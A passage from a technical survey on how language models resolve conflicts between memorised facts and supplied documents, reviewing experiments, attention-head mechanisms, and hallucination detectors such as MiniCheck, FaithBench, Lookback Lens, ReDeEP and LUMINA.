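Both numbers vary widely. Longpre and colleagues report that models went back to the original answer up to 20 percent of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75 percent after training on another. The 96 percent appears to come from ChatGPT alone. On PopQA, a Wikidata-based question set, it kept its remembered answer in 3.7 percent of cases when all the evidence contradicted that answer. The other models ranged from 1.7 to 15.8 percent. On a set of true-or-false questions requiring several steps of reasoning, one small model, Vicuna-7B, kept its own answer 44.9 percent of the time.

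Even so, the gap is real, and much of it comes from how the researchers made the false passages. Swapping a name leaves clues to the old answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a sentence names London as the capital of the USA but then mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. When they tested the same models on both kinds of passage, the models often kept their memorized answers after edited passages but mostly dropped them after freshly written, fluent ones. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same tendency in 31 open models. Replacing a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model give the text's answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

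Lengthening a passage may change more than its coherence. Fluent passages tend to repeat their claim, and repetition alone has a strong effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false sentence twice, models in the Pythia family gave the false answer 85 to 97 percent of the time. Irrelevant text can also affect how often models give the false answer. A paragraph on plant cells, inserted between the false sentence and the question, raised one Pythia model's rate from 29 to 93 percent but lowered the rate in several other model families.

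The models' training differed too. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned their models to answer questions from retrieved passages, some of which did not contain the answer. The models relied more on memory when retrieval during training had been worse, and rarely relied on it when the training passages always contained the answer. Much of what they remembered also came from the fine-tuning itself. In one model the memorisation ratio was 29.5 percent on questions it had trained on, but 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot without that training would behave.

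### The three regimes

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies mixed up three situations, or "regimes", in which different factors decide the outcome. When the model is given only a document, the quality of the document matters most. When the model's own answer can also affect the outcome, how well the model has learned the fact matters most. When the instructions specify a source, they largely decide the outcome.

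The test used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, Jeripity Venkata picked a false answer of the right type and stated it bluntly in a sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed. Five models answered each question alone and then with the false sentence in front of it. They also answered after a reminder of their earlier answer, and again in a two-turn conversation, where that answer appeared as the model's own turn and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. The test took 9,970 calls to the models, including 1,000 that tested two opposite instructions on 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that adopted the false statement.

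| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

A fact's popularity made little difference when the document was presented alone, except for Llama. It mattered much more once the model had committed to an answer. Claude then accepted the false statement for 95.3 percent of obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of popular ones, and Llama did so for 84.6 and 53.8 percent. Gemini's rate was nearly the same for both groups. Across the five models, each unit increase in the logarithm of page views reduced the odds of following the document by 31 to 40 percent.

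Part of this effect probably reflects whether the model had memorized an answer at all. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly. After a simple reminder of its earlier answer, Llama accepted the false statement 57 percent of the time if that answer had been right and 83 percent if it had been wrong.

Popularity may matter less for facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes tests on a dataset of fixed, changing and disputed facts. Models resisted a contradicting text more when the fact was of a kind that changes, and this distinction predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is a problem for retrieval, which is most needed for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect in PopQA, using the number of edits to each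 subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. But PopQA consists mostly of stable facts about films and books, where an edit seldom means that the fact has changed.

In the two-turn condition, the model's earlier answer is part of its context, so a model that repeats that answer may be copying it from the conversation rather than recalling it. The drop from the first column to the second therefore does not measure memory alone, though memory must play some part, because popularity affects the results. DeepSeek's drop also overstates how often it kept its own answer. It did so only about a fifth of the time in that condition, and another quarter of its answers matched neither candidate.

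The study has other limits. It is the work of a single independent researcher. Its scoring searched answers for matching strings of at least six characters, which can miss short surnames. Some of the false answers were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and a model might reject those on plausibility alone. Leaving out the 60 questions where Llama had resisted the lone document weakened the popularity effect in Llama but did not remove it. DeepSeek's rates by popularity average about 63 percent, not 71, so the figures in the last column seem to omit answers that matched neither candidate. Every document was one blunt sentence, so the study did not test its own claim that coherence is what matters when a document stands alone.

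The effect of instructions is the most convincing result, because the questions and documents were the same in both conditions and the difference was far too large for scoring errors to explain. It suggests that Claude and GPT-5.5 often repeat a document's false claims because they interpret the question as being about the document, and that they can still give their own answers when asked.

### How much depends on the wording

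Fouilhé and colleagues set out to repeat an experiment from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). Yu and colleagues gave small models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Models gave the correct answer (here, "Warsaw") more often when they were larger and when the country appeared often in the training data.

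Across the 31 newer and older models, larger models still tended to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The effect of frequency was less consistent. It was clear in 17 models but practically absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Post-training reduced memorised answers by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family but raised them by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

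Phrasing had the largest effect. Given a false statement and then a plain question, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital. When the researchers replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the memorised capital 95 percent of the time. A figure for how stubborn a model is therefore means little without the exact prompt. (The researchers used raw prompts with no chat formatting and allowed ten tokens for the answer, so models trained to reason first had no chance to do so.)

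They also found that some models only appear faithful to the text. When Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters were asked who wrote certain books, without being given any text, they got none right. So when these models followed a text that named the wrong author, they were not overriding a correct answer learned in training.

Memory override does not appear to be a constant danger in retrieval systems. Augenstein's group compared artificial tests with text retrieved in practice and found that the retrieved text rarely conflicted with the model's memory. The artificial tests also exaggerated how often models reject the text they are given. The danger is greatest when the world has changed since training. Fouilhé and colleagues mention the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the final in 2026. A model trained before that final must follow the text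 over its memory to name the current champion.

### Attention heads that favour memory or the text

Current language models process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are small components that move information from earlier tokens to the token being processed. The outputs of all the heads are added into a running total, along with those of other components, and the total determines the next token. Researchers can therefore estimate how far one head pushes the model towards either answer. In Yu and colleagues' method, the push from head $h$ is

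$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{text}} - u_{\text{mem}})^{\top} W_O^{h} z_h ,$$

where $z_h$ is the head's output, $W_O^h$ is the matrix that converts it into a contribution to the total, and $u_{\text{text}}$ and $u_{\text{mem}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two answers. A positive value favours the answer in the text and a negative one favours the memorised answer.

Yu and colleagues examined all 384 attention heads of a Pythia model and found one, in layer 15, that consistently promoted the memorised capital. They then multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which reversed its effect. Over 62,992 prompts, the altered model gave the city in the text 88 percent of the time and the memorised one 4 percent. Making the model keep to its memory instead proved harder. They also report that the mechanism did not necessarily carry over well to other tasks.

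Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the steps in between by blocking attention between particular words in GPT-2 XL. Information about the question reaches the final position first. In later layers some heads, which they call memory heads, draw the remembered capital from the country's name. Others, which they call context heads, copy the city stated in the text. The conflict arises where the two streams meet. Jin and colleagues then removed the heads that worked against the source they wanted. In tests on capitals with eight models, this raised the use of memory from 49.7 to 93.7 percent on average, or the use of the text from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Heads identified with questions about capitals also affected questions about languages and continents. (ReDeEP, a detection method described in the next section, scores copying and recall separately.)

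One of their results bears on the three-regime study. When the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6 percent of the time, by copying the name from the prompt rather than recalling it from memory, as it had before. A model that repeats its own earlier answer in a conversation could also be copying it from the text.

Later work undermined the idea that each attention head has a fixed role. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared the effects of single false sentences and coherent false passages on Gemma-2B. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the text's answer when the text was a single sentence. With a coherent passage, removing two of those heads lowered that probability instead. For one of these two, removal changed the probability by +0.13 with the single sentence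 and −0.17 with the passage.

Removing several heads together also helped less than the sum of their separate effects. When given coherent false passages, the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because each head's behaviour depends on input from earlier layers, so a change in an early layer can alter what later heads do.

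Yu and colleagues' result still holds for the prompts they used, but a head that promotes the memorized answer when the context is one short sentence may act differently when the context is a retrieved article. Anyone who disables a single head to make a model follow documents would need to test the model on the kind of documents it will be used with. Jin and colleagues warned that the heads they identified may have other functions and that removing them might damage the model's other abilities. Context-aware decoding, discussed later as a way to keep answers faithful to the text, changes the output probabilities without altering the heads.

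### Misreading without a rival memory

Researchers can test how models read a text when they can't answer from memory by making up the facts in it. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and made ten fictitious versions of each, replacing the real names and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version consistent, so that casualties still added up to their total and events stayed in order. An AI model drafted 12 questions for each article, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half.

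All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On questions that needed reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and the largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 points. Even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent over the whole benchmark, so its error rate rose by nearly 80 percent. Questions that only required finding a stated fact also became harder, significantly so for six of the nine models. More reasoning did not close the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 at its highest.

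Only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real-world fact in the original article. If memory override caused these errors, such matches should have occurred often. The models mostly got the fictitious text wrong in some other way, and familiar names seem to have helped them read the original. This count would miss cases where a model used a remembered fact in an intermediate step, such as the real launch date in a calculation, and reached an answer that matched neither version. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

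Conflict between a document and the model's memory made the task harder when the document mixed real and invented names. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers approached half, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. A half-altered document contradicts more of what the model learned in training about real people and places than a wholly fictitious one does.

Older experiments show some of the ways models misread a text. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that could answer only by selecting words from the passage, so it could not supply a name from memory that the passage lacked. After they replaced the answers in the passages, the model almost never gave the original answer, but it chose something other than the substitute at least 15 percent of the time on questions it had previously got right. In a sample of 40 such answers, about two thirds were unrelated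 words from the passage. Another of their models, asked how many farmers there are in the United States, gave the number of agricultural workers, which appeared next to the number of farmers in the text. The substitutes were sometimes nonsensical, which made the passages harder to read than ordinary text, but the confusion is similar to that in the summary that attributed José Aldo's title defence to Conor McGregor.

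Models can also ignore a word that reverses a sentence's meaning. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed their false statement to say that the capital is *not* the named city, the smallest Pythia model was still about as likely to choose that city. The "not" had more effect on larger models, and in the 12-billion-parameter model the rate of choosing the named city fell by 42 percentage points. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports a similar finding from Chen and colleagues (2022), who altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. Models largely ignored the change and still gave the name that appeared in the passage. In both cases, the models seem to respond more to the presence of a plausible name than to the claim made about it.

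A model can base its answer on a text that has nothing to do with the question. Xie and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant passage and a question they had previously answered from memory. Llama2-7B based its answer on the passage 92 percent of the time. ChatGPT did so 18 percent of the time. It mostly responded that it was uncertain, and it gave its earlier answer in only 10 percent of cases. Retrieving the wrong page can therefore prevent a model from giving a correct answer that it would otherwise have given.

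Models also have trouble joining facts from separate places. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT chose between two answers, each with its own supporting evidence. When the researchers split the evidence for its preferred answer into separate facts, it switched to the other answer in 38 percent of cases, though the facts had not changed.

Details are easier to lose in a long text, and Augenstein reports that models are less faithful to long contexts. A statement's position also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues placed their false statement among about 512 tokens of true statements about other capitals. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the stated city 30 percent of the time when the statement came at the beginning and 8 percent when it was in the middle. Because the statement conflicted with an answer the model had memorized, the test cannot show whether the model failed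 to detect the statement or detected it but used its memorized answer instead. There is also no simple rule about where to put important facts. With ordinary prose as the filler, a larger Pythia model used the statement 93 percent of the time when it came first, but only 41 percent when it came immediately before the question.

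## Detecting statements the supplied text does not support

A detector can check an answer against its source text without knowing why the model went wrong. Comparing the answer with the memo exposes both "Canberra", which the model recalled from memory, and "12 March", which it misread from the memo. Most detectors make this comparison using only the text and the answer. Others measure a model's internal activity to try to infer whether the answer came from the text or from the weights, which requires access to that model's weights.

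### Checking claim by claim

An external checker usually starts by splitting the answer into claims, each short enough to be right or wrong as a whole. It selects passages of the source that might be relevant to each claim. An entailment model then scores from 0 to 1 how likely each passage is to support the claim, and the checker combines the scores into a verdict.

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives a formal version. A classifier $M$ takes a document $D_{i,j}$ and a claim $c_i$ and returns 1 for "supported" or 0 for "unsupported". The verdict on the claim is

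$$\max_j M(D_{i,j}, c_i),$$

so one supporting document is enough. In practice $M$ produces a score, and anything above 0.5 counts as support.

Suppose a chatbot summarises the office memo like this: "The Australian team is moving to Sydney. Priya Nair will run the office, and all the government clients will be close by." The memo says "most" of the clients, not all. An entailment model might give the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

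| Claim | Memo sentence 1 (the move) | Memo sentence 2 (the clients) | Memo sentence 3 (Nair) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Australian team is moving to Sydney | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Priya Nair will run the office | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All the government clients will be close by | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The answer fails with a score of 0.25 if the program takes the minimum of the last column, but passes with 0.73 if it takes the mean, even though the error is still there. One low score lowers the mean less in a longer answer. If 19 claims score 0.97 and one scores 0.25, the mean is 0.93.

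Taking the minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistake by the checker can fail a faithful answer. If the checker wrongly scores a supported claim below 0.5 one time in 20, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 claims, all supported, has a 64 percent chance of failing. When a person will read the results, it is better to show the verdict on each claim than to combine them.

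Splitting a text into facts also costs money, because the entailment model has to check each fact separately. Tang, Laban and Durrett cite machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contained 26 to 41 facts. Checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 calls to the model for each biography.

They found little benefit from splitting sentences further into single facts. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3 to 75.6 percent, but their own best model's fell from 74.7 to 73.3 percent, and the number of checks grew two- to fourfold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags, so guessing scores 50 percent.

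### Checkers trained for the job

Ordinary entailment models learn mostly from short pairs of sentences, which prepares them poorly for checking summaries of long documents. *MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker says that airlines will blame weather and labour problems as factors outside their control. The other accepts the weather excuse but not the labour one. A model's summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To catch the error, a checker has to recognise that the summary claims two disagreements, then combine remarks by both speakers.

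Tang, Laban and Durrett built training data around this difficulty. In one method, they had GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination, and then a document containing all the sentences. Leaving one sentence out of the document usually produced a near-identical text that no longer supported the claim. The other method deleted sentences one at a time from real documents. The two methods gave about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

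The best resulting model has 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It scored 74.7 percent on ten human-labelled datasets, nearly matching GPT-4 and beating the best earlier specialised checker, which scored 70.4 percent. Checking all 13,000 claims in the test cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) scores how consistent a summary is with its source. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems, developed it and uses it for a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, was trained partly on the RAGTruth dataset. Other details of its training are confidential.

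RAGTruth (Niu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard collection of errors that models made when given a source text. Six models answered questions from retrieved passages, summarised news articles and wrote descriptions of businesses from structured data. Annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support. Detectors trained on these annotations can highlight the faulty part of an answer. LettuceDetect, for example, classifies an answer token by token. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as efficient but poor at generalising across models.

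Researchers can also ask a general model, without the special training, whether the source supports the answer. They call a model used this way an LLM judge. Tamber and colleagues compared both approaches on four collections of human-labelled summaries. The table gives average balanced accuracy. Where they tried two prompts on whole summaries, it shows the result from the better one.

| Checker | Parameters | Claims checked separately | Whole summary at once |
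|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa version) | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | undisclosed | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting the summary helped the smaller checkers and hurt the larger ones, though the judges' prompts also differed between the two columns. A 355-million-parameter model trained on single sentences probably has trouble with a whole paragraph. A large judge can handle the paragraph and may be less accurate when it sees a claim without the surrounding text. Stronger judges than GPT-4o now exist, so the best judges should do at least this well.

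### FaithBench and the hard cases

Average scores don't show how well detectors find errors that are difficult to see. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected such errors in *FaithBench*. They took passages from Vectara's leaderboard, each with summaries by ten models, ran five popular detectors on the summaries, and kept the passages where the detectors disagreed most. After removing garbled passages, they had 660 summaries, which 11 annotators, most of them specialists in the subject, marked phrase by phrase.

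The annotators used three labels for suspect phrases. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true. A "benign" hallucination is not in the passage, but common knowledge or sound reasoning supports it and a reader would accept it. The New South Wales answer about the memo would be benign. The "questionable" label is for phrases that reasonable people disagree about. In the first round, before the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement could be as low as zero.

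Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained anything unwanted or questionable. By that standard, the detectors' balanced accuracy ranged from 45 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 58 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 51 percent, and three versions of MiniCheck scored 50 to 55 percent.

These numbers do not mean that detectors are useless, because Bao and colleagues chose the passages using the outputs of five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Any detector will score poorly on cases chosen because its output differs from the others'. However, MiniCheck and GPT-4-Turbo were not used in the selection and scored hardly better.

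Some of the difficulty comes from unclear labels. When Tamber and colleagues excluded summaries labelled benign or questionable, GPT-4o scored 62.5 percent with much the same prompt, up from 56. The best judge they tried, o3-mini, reached 68.8 percent, which is still poor given that human annotators agreed the remaining errors were errors.

Tamber and colleagues then tested FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge annotated summaries of the same article. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, so to assess one, the judge receives the other nine with the annotators' marks, which show the faulty phrases, the relevant parts of the source and the labels. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the clear cases rose from 68.8 to 84 percent. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. The method also helped on RAGTruth, where accuracy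 on descriptions of businesses rose from 75 to 85 percent.

However, FaithJudge works only on documents for which people have already annotated other answers. It suits a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but a company whose chatbot answers questions about recent contracts has no such annotations. FaithJudge is also still unreliable on benign summaries, of which it passed 50 and flagged 34.

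Even 84 percent is less comfortable than it sounds if errors are rare. Suppose 5 percent of a system's answers are unfaithful, and a checker has FaithJudge's rates on both kinds of summary. Then only about a quarter of the answers it flags are really unfaithful, and the rest are false alarms. (FaithBench summaries are harder than most, so the false alarm rate on ordinary answers should be lower.)

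### Planted errors and long documents

Good labels are expensive, so many researchers create errors by telling a model to insert them, but detection scores on these planted errors can be misleading. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on HaluEval, a benchmark of planted errors, where it scored an F1 of 99.6 percent. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the detector finds.) The same kind of detector scored 66 to 69 percent on benchmarks of errors that models made naturally. Detectors apparently learn to recognise the style of planted errors instead of learning the harder skill of comparing two texts.

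Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 natural answers, with sources of up to 94,000 characters and up to six human labels per answer. They picked questions on which a large commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because such answers were more likely to be wrong. About 35 percent of the answers contained hallucinations. A simple LLM judge did about as well as more elaborate detectors, and all of them could be improved a lot.

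Older checkers handle long documents poorly because they can read only a short stretch of text at a time. *LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on summaries of novels, with sources of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of its 600 test summaries contain errors, some made naturally by three models and others planted. The planted errors are of eight types, such as swapped characters or reversed causes. To check a sentence, a detector may need to connect events several chapters apart. Current models struggled with the test, and some gave verdicts that correlated negatively with the correct labels, which is worse than guessing.

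*Fast and Faithful* (2026) describes a faster checker that reads a whole document at once, and tests it on documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. However, the errors in its long-document test were written by a model instructed to produce them, and a program labelled them. Given Chen and colleagues' results, a good score on such errors is weak evidence of how well the checker detects natural ones.

### Reading the source from the model's activity

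A sentence is more likely to be wrong about the document if the model did not use the document while writing it, so measuring that use may help detect errors. External checkers do not measure it, but several other detectors try to do so directly.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use only attention, the weights with which each attention head draws on earlier tokens. For each head, at each step of the answer, they compute a lookback ratio

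$$r = \frac{a}{a + b},$$

where $a$ is the head's average attention on each token of the context and $b$ is its average on each token the model has already written. A high ratio means that the head is looking back at the source. Suppose 80 percent of the attention goes to a source of 1,000 tokens and 20 percent to the 50 tokens written so far. The averages are 0.0008 and 0.004, so the ratio is 0.17. After 200 tokens, the same 80–20 split would give a ratio of 0.44, so the ratio reflects length as well as reading.

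Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, each of which gives one ratio per token. Chuang and colleagues averaged these ratios over a stretch of text and trained a simple linear classifier to predict whether GPT-4o had marked the stretch as unsupported. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unsupported stretch above a random supported one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On summaries and question answering, the classifier reached 0.89 to 0.91 when tested on the task it had trained on, and 0.82 to 0.85 on the other task.

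Those results assume that someone has already marked the passages to be classified, which is not the case in actual use. Chuang and colleagues therefore also ran the classifier over every eight tokens, and its AUROC on a new task fell to 0.66. A classifier trained on the model's full internal state scored 0.95 to 0.97 on the task it was trained on, but only 0.56 to 0.59 on a new one. The classifier based on attention ratios transfers better, but 0.66 is still too low to rely on.

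Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measure use of the text and use of memory separately. For the text, they take the 10 percent of context tokens to which a head attends most. They average the model's final-layer representations of those tokens into a vector $e$, and compare it with $x_n$, the representation of the token at the current position:

$$\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert x_n \rVert}.$$

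This external context score is high when the model is writing something close in meaning to what the head is reading.

For memory, they look at the feed-forward networks. These are the other main component of each layer, and earlier research suggests that they store much of what a model learned in training. Sun and colleagues convert the model's running total into a probability for every possible next token, once before the feed-forward network in layer $l$ adds its output and once after. The parametric knowledge score is the distance between the two distributions,

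$$\mathcal{P}_n^{l} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{before},\,l}) \,\Vert\, q(x_n^{\text{after},\,l})\big),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. ReDeEP adds up the parametric scores of selected layers, subtracts the context scores of selected heads, with a weight on each sum, and averages the result over the answer.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on faithful answers than on hallucinated ones. The feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher parametric scores on the hallucinated answers.

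Sun and colleagues also tested whether these components mattered. They replaced the attention of the 32 heads that most tend to copy with random noise, and separately multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes disturbed the model's probabilities for faithful answers significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring components did. This is evidence that the components help the model use a text, but weaker evidence that they caused the natural errors, because a tenfold boost is far outside normal operation and the test used only faithful answers.

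The best version of ReDeEP reached an AUROC of 0.75 on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B and 0.82 on those from Llama-2-13B. RAGAS, an external method in which another model checks the answer's claims, reached 0.73 and 0.75. The internal signals therefore improve detection, but only slightly for the smaller model.

### LUMINA's two signals

ReDeEP requires someone to choose the heads and layers for each model and dataset. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) avoids this by measuring the model's use of the text from how the text affects the output. It computes the next-token probabilities with the real documents in the prompt, giving a distribution $P$, and again with random documents in their place, giving $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ are far apart, the model depends on the documents.

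The distance they use is the maximum mean discrepancy, which takes the tokens' meanings into account, so that switching between near-synonyms counts for little. With their choice of similarity measure it simplifies to

$$\mathcal{E}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big\lVert \sum_v P(v)\,\hat E_v - \sum_v Q(v)\,\hat E_v \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat E_v$ is the vector that represents token $v$, scaled to length one. To save time, they use only the 100 most probable tokens.

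For the use of memory, they track how late in the network the model settles on its next token. Let $p$ be the final probability of the most likely token, $f_l$ the probability that layer $l$ would give it, and $H_l$ the entropy (the uncertainty) of layer $l$'s whole distribution. For a model with $L$ layers, the score is

$$\mathcal{I}_t = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1 - \min\{f_l/p,\,1\}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}.$$

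The numerator is large when even late layers have not reached the final choice. Yeh and colleagues take that to mean the model is still adding information from its weights. They adjust the score when the model writes a token other than the most likely one. A token's hallucination score is $\lambda\,\mathcal{I}_t - (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{E}_t$, with $\lambda = 0.5$, and an answer's score is the average over its tokens.

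The table shows Yeh and colleagues' AUROC figures on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, Ridder and Schilling's earlier dataset of questions about recent Wikipedia facts. The table also includes one much simpler baseline, the model's average uncertainty per token.

| Model | RAGTruth: uncertainty | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: LUMINA | HalluRAG: uncertainty | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
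| Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The high HalluRAG scores rest on little data. The published precision and recall imply about 79 answers for each model, of which only 10 to 20 were hallucinated. Plain uncertainty also scored within a point of LUMINA for Llama-2-7B. On RAGTruth, which is larger, LUMINA ranges from five points ahead of ReDeEP to slightly behind it.

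Yeh and colleagues did more than Sun and colleagues to check that their scores measure what they should. The text score was higher with documents than without them, and the memory score was lower. Both differences were statistically significant, but each test included more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a modest difference in averages significant. An average difference in the expected direction also does not make a score reliable for a single sentence.

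A different model from the one that wrote the answer can compute the scores. Tan and colleagues computed ReDeEP's two scores with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained a classifier on them. On GPT-4.1 mini's answers to questions about company reports, the classifier reached an F1 of 75 percent, close to the 77 percent of GPT-5 acting as a judge. It found 94 percent of the labelled errors, but 37 percent of its flags were false alarms. The labels came from another detector, LettuceDetect, with language models as a second check, so the test partly measures agreement between detectors.

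This success is useful because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4.1 mini's internal activity. It also weakens the usual explanation of why such detectors work. Activity inside Qwen reflects at most how well the answer fits the document as Qwen represents them, not whether GPT-4.1 mini relied on its memory. The method is therefore closer to an external checker than to a way of tracing the original model's sources. Tan and colleagues also did not find in Qwen the link between copying heads and context scores that Sun and colleagues had found in Llama.

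### Is heavy use of memory a sign of error?

ReDeEP and LUMINA treat a large contribution from the model's memory as a warning sign. Lookback Lens similarly assumes that a model attending little to the source is probably departing from it. These assumptions can fail when a model answers correctly from memory, or when it uses the text heavily but gets it wrong.

Sun and colleagues partly tested how the detector handles answers the model already knew. They took questions that Llama-2-7B had answered faithfully with documents, asked them again without the documents, and kept those it could still answer. With the documents present, the model had relied more on the text and less on memory for these answers than for hallucinated ones. So knowing a fact does not by itself set off the detector when the document states the same fact. But they compared the known answers only with hallucinations. A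 fairer test would compare them with faithful answers that the model could not have given without the documents.

Some false alarms occur when the document is poor. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 50 of LUMINA's false alarms by cause, and it attributed 24 percent to vague or irrelevant documents. In these cases the model either used its own knowledge or replied that it could not answer. It is defensible to flag a fact the model added, even a true one, but flagging an honest "unable to answer" is a mistake, and a harmful one if it discourages the behaviour users most need when retrieval fails. GPT-5 attributed another 32 percent of the false alarms to wrong labels in RAGTruth.

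Misreadings are a more serious problem for the assumption. The summary that credited José Aldo's title defence to Conor McGregor took every element from the article. Replacing that article with random documents would have changed the model's probabilities completely, so LUMINA's text score would have been high and the error would have looked well grounded. In Tighidet and colleagues' results on fictitious articles, few of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real-world fact, which suggests that such cases are common.

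Sun and colleagues' own data support this. They examined hallucinated answers from Llama-2-7B and had GPT-4o judge whether the heads were attending to the part of the document that exposed the error. GPT-4o judged that they were in 77.5 percent of cases. In those cases the model attended to the right passage but lost its content afterwards, so a detector that measures only attention would have missed the error. ReDeEP's context score can catch some of these cases because it also compares the passage with what the model writes. But it can miss an error such as "12 March" for "2 March", because the two dates are nearly identical in meaning by a similarity measure.

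Of 50 errors that LUMINA missed, GPT-5 classified 64 percent as occurring in mostly faithful summaries with a small part that contradicted the source. Averaging explains some of these misses, as in the memo example, where two well-supported claims hid a false one. Scoring each sentence separately should catch some of these errors, but it would not help when a sentence misreports a passage the model was using.

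The evidence shows that hallucinated answers tend to show less use of the supplied text, which is why these detectors beat chance. For judging a single sentence, the signal works best when the model has overridden the text with its memory or invented something. Detecting misreadings still requires an external comparison.

### Where both kinds of detector fail

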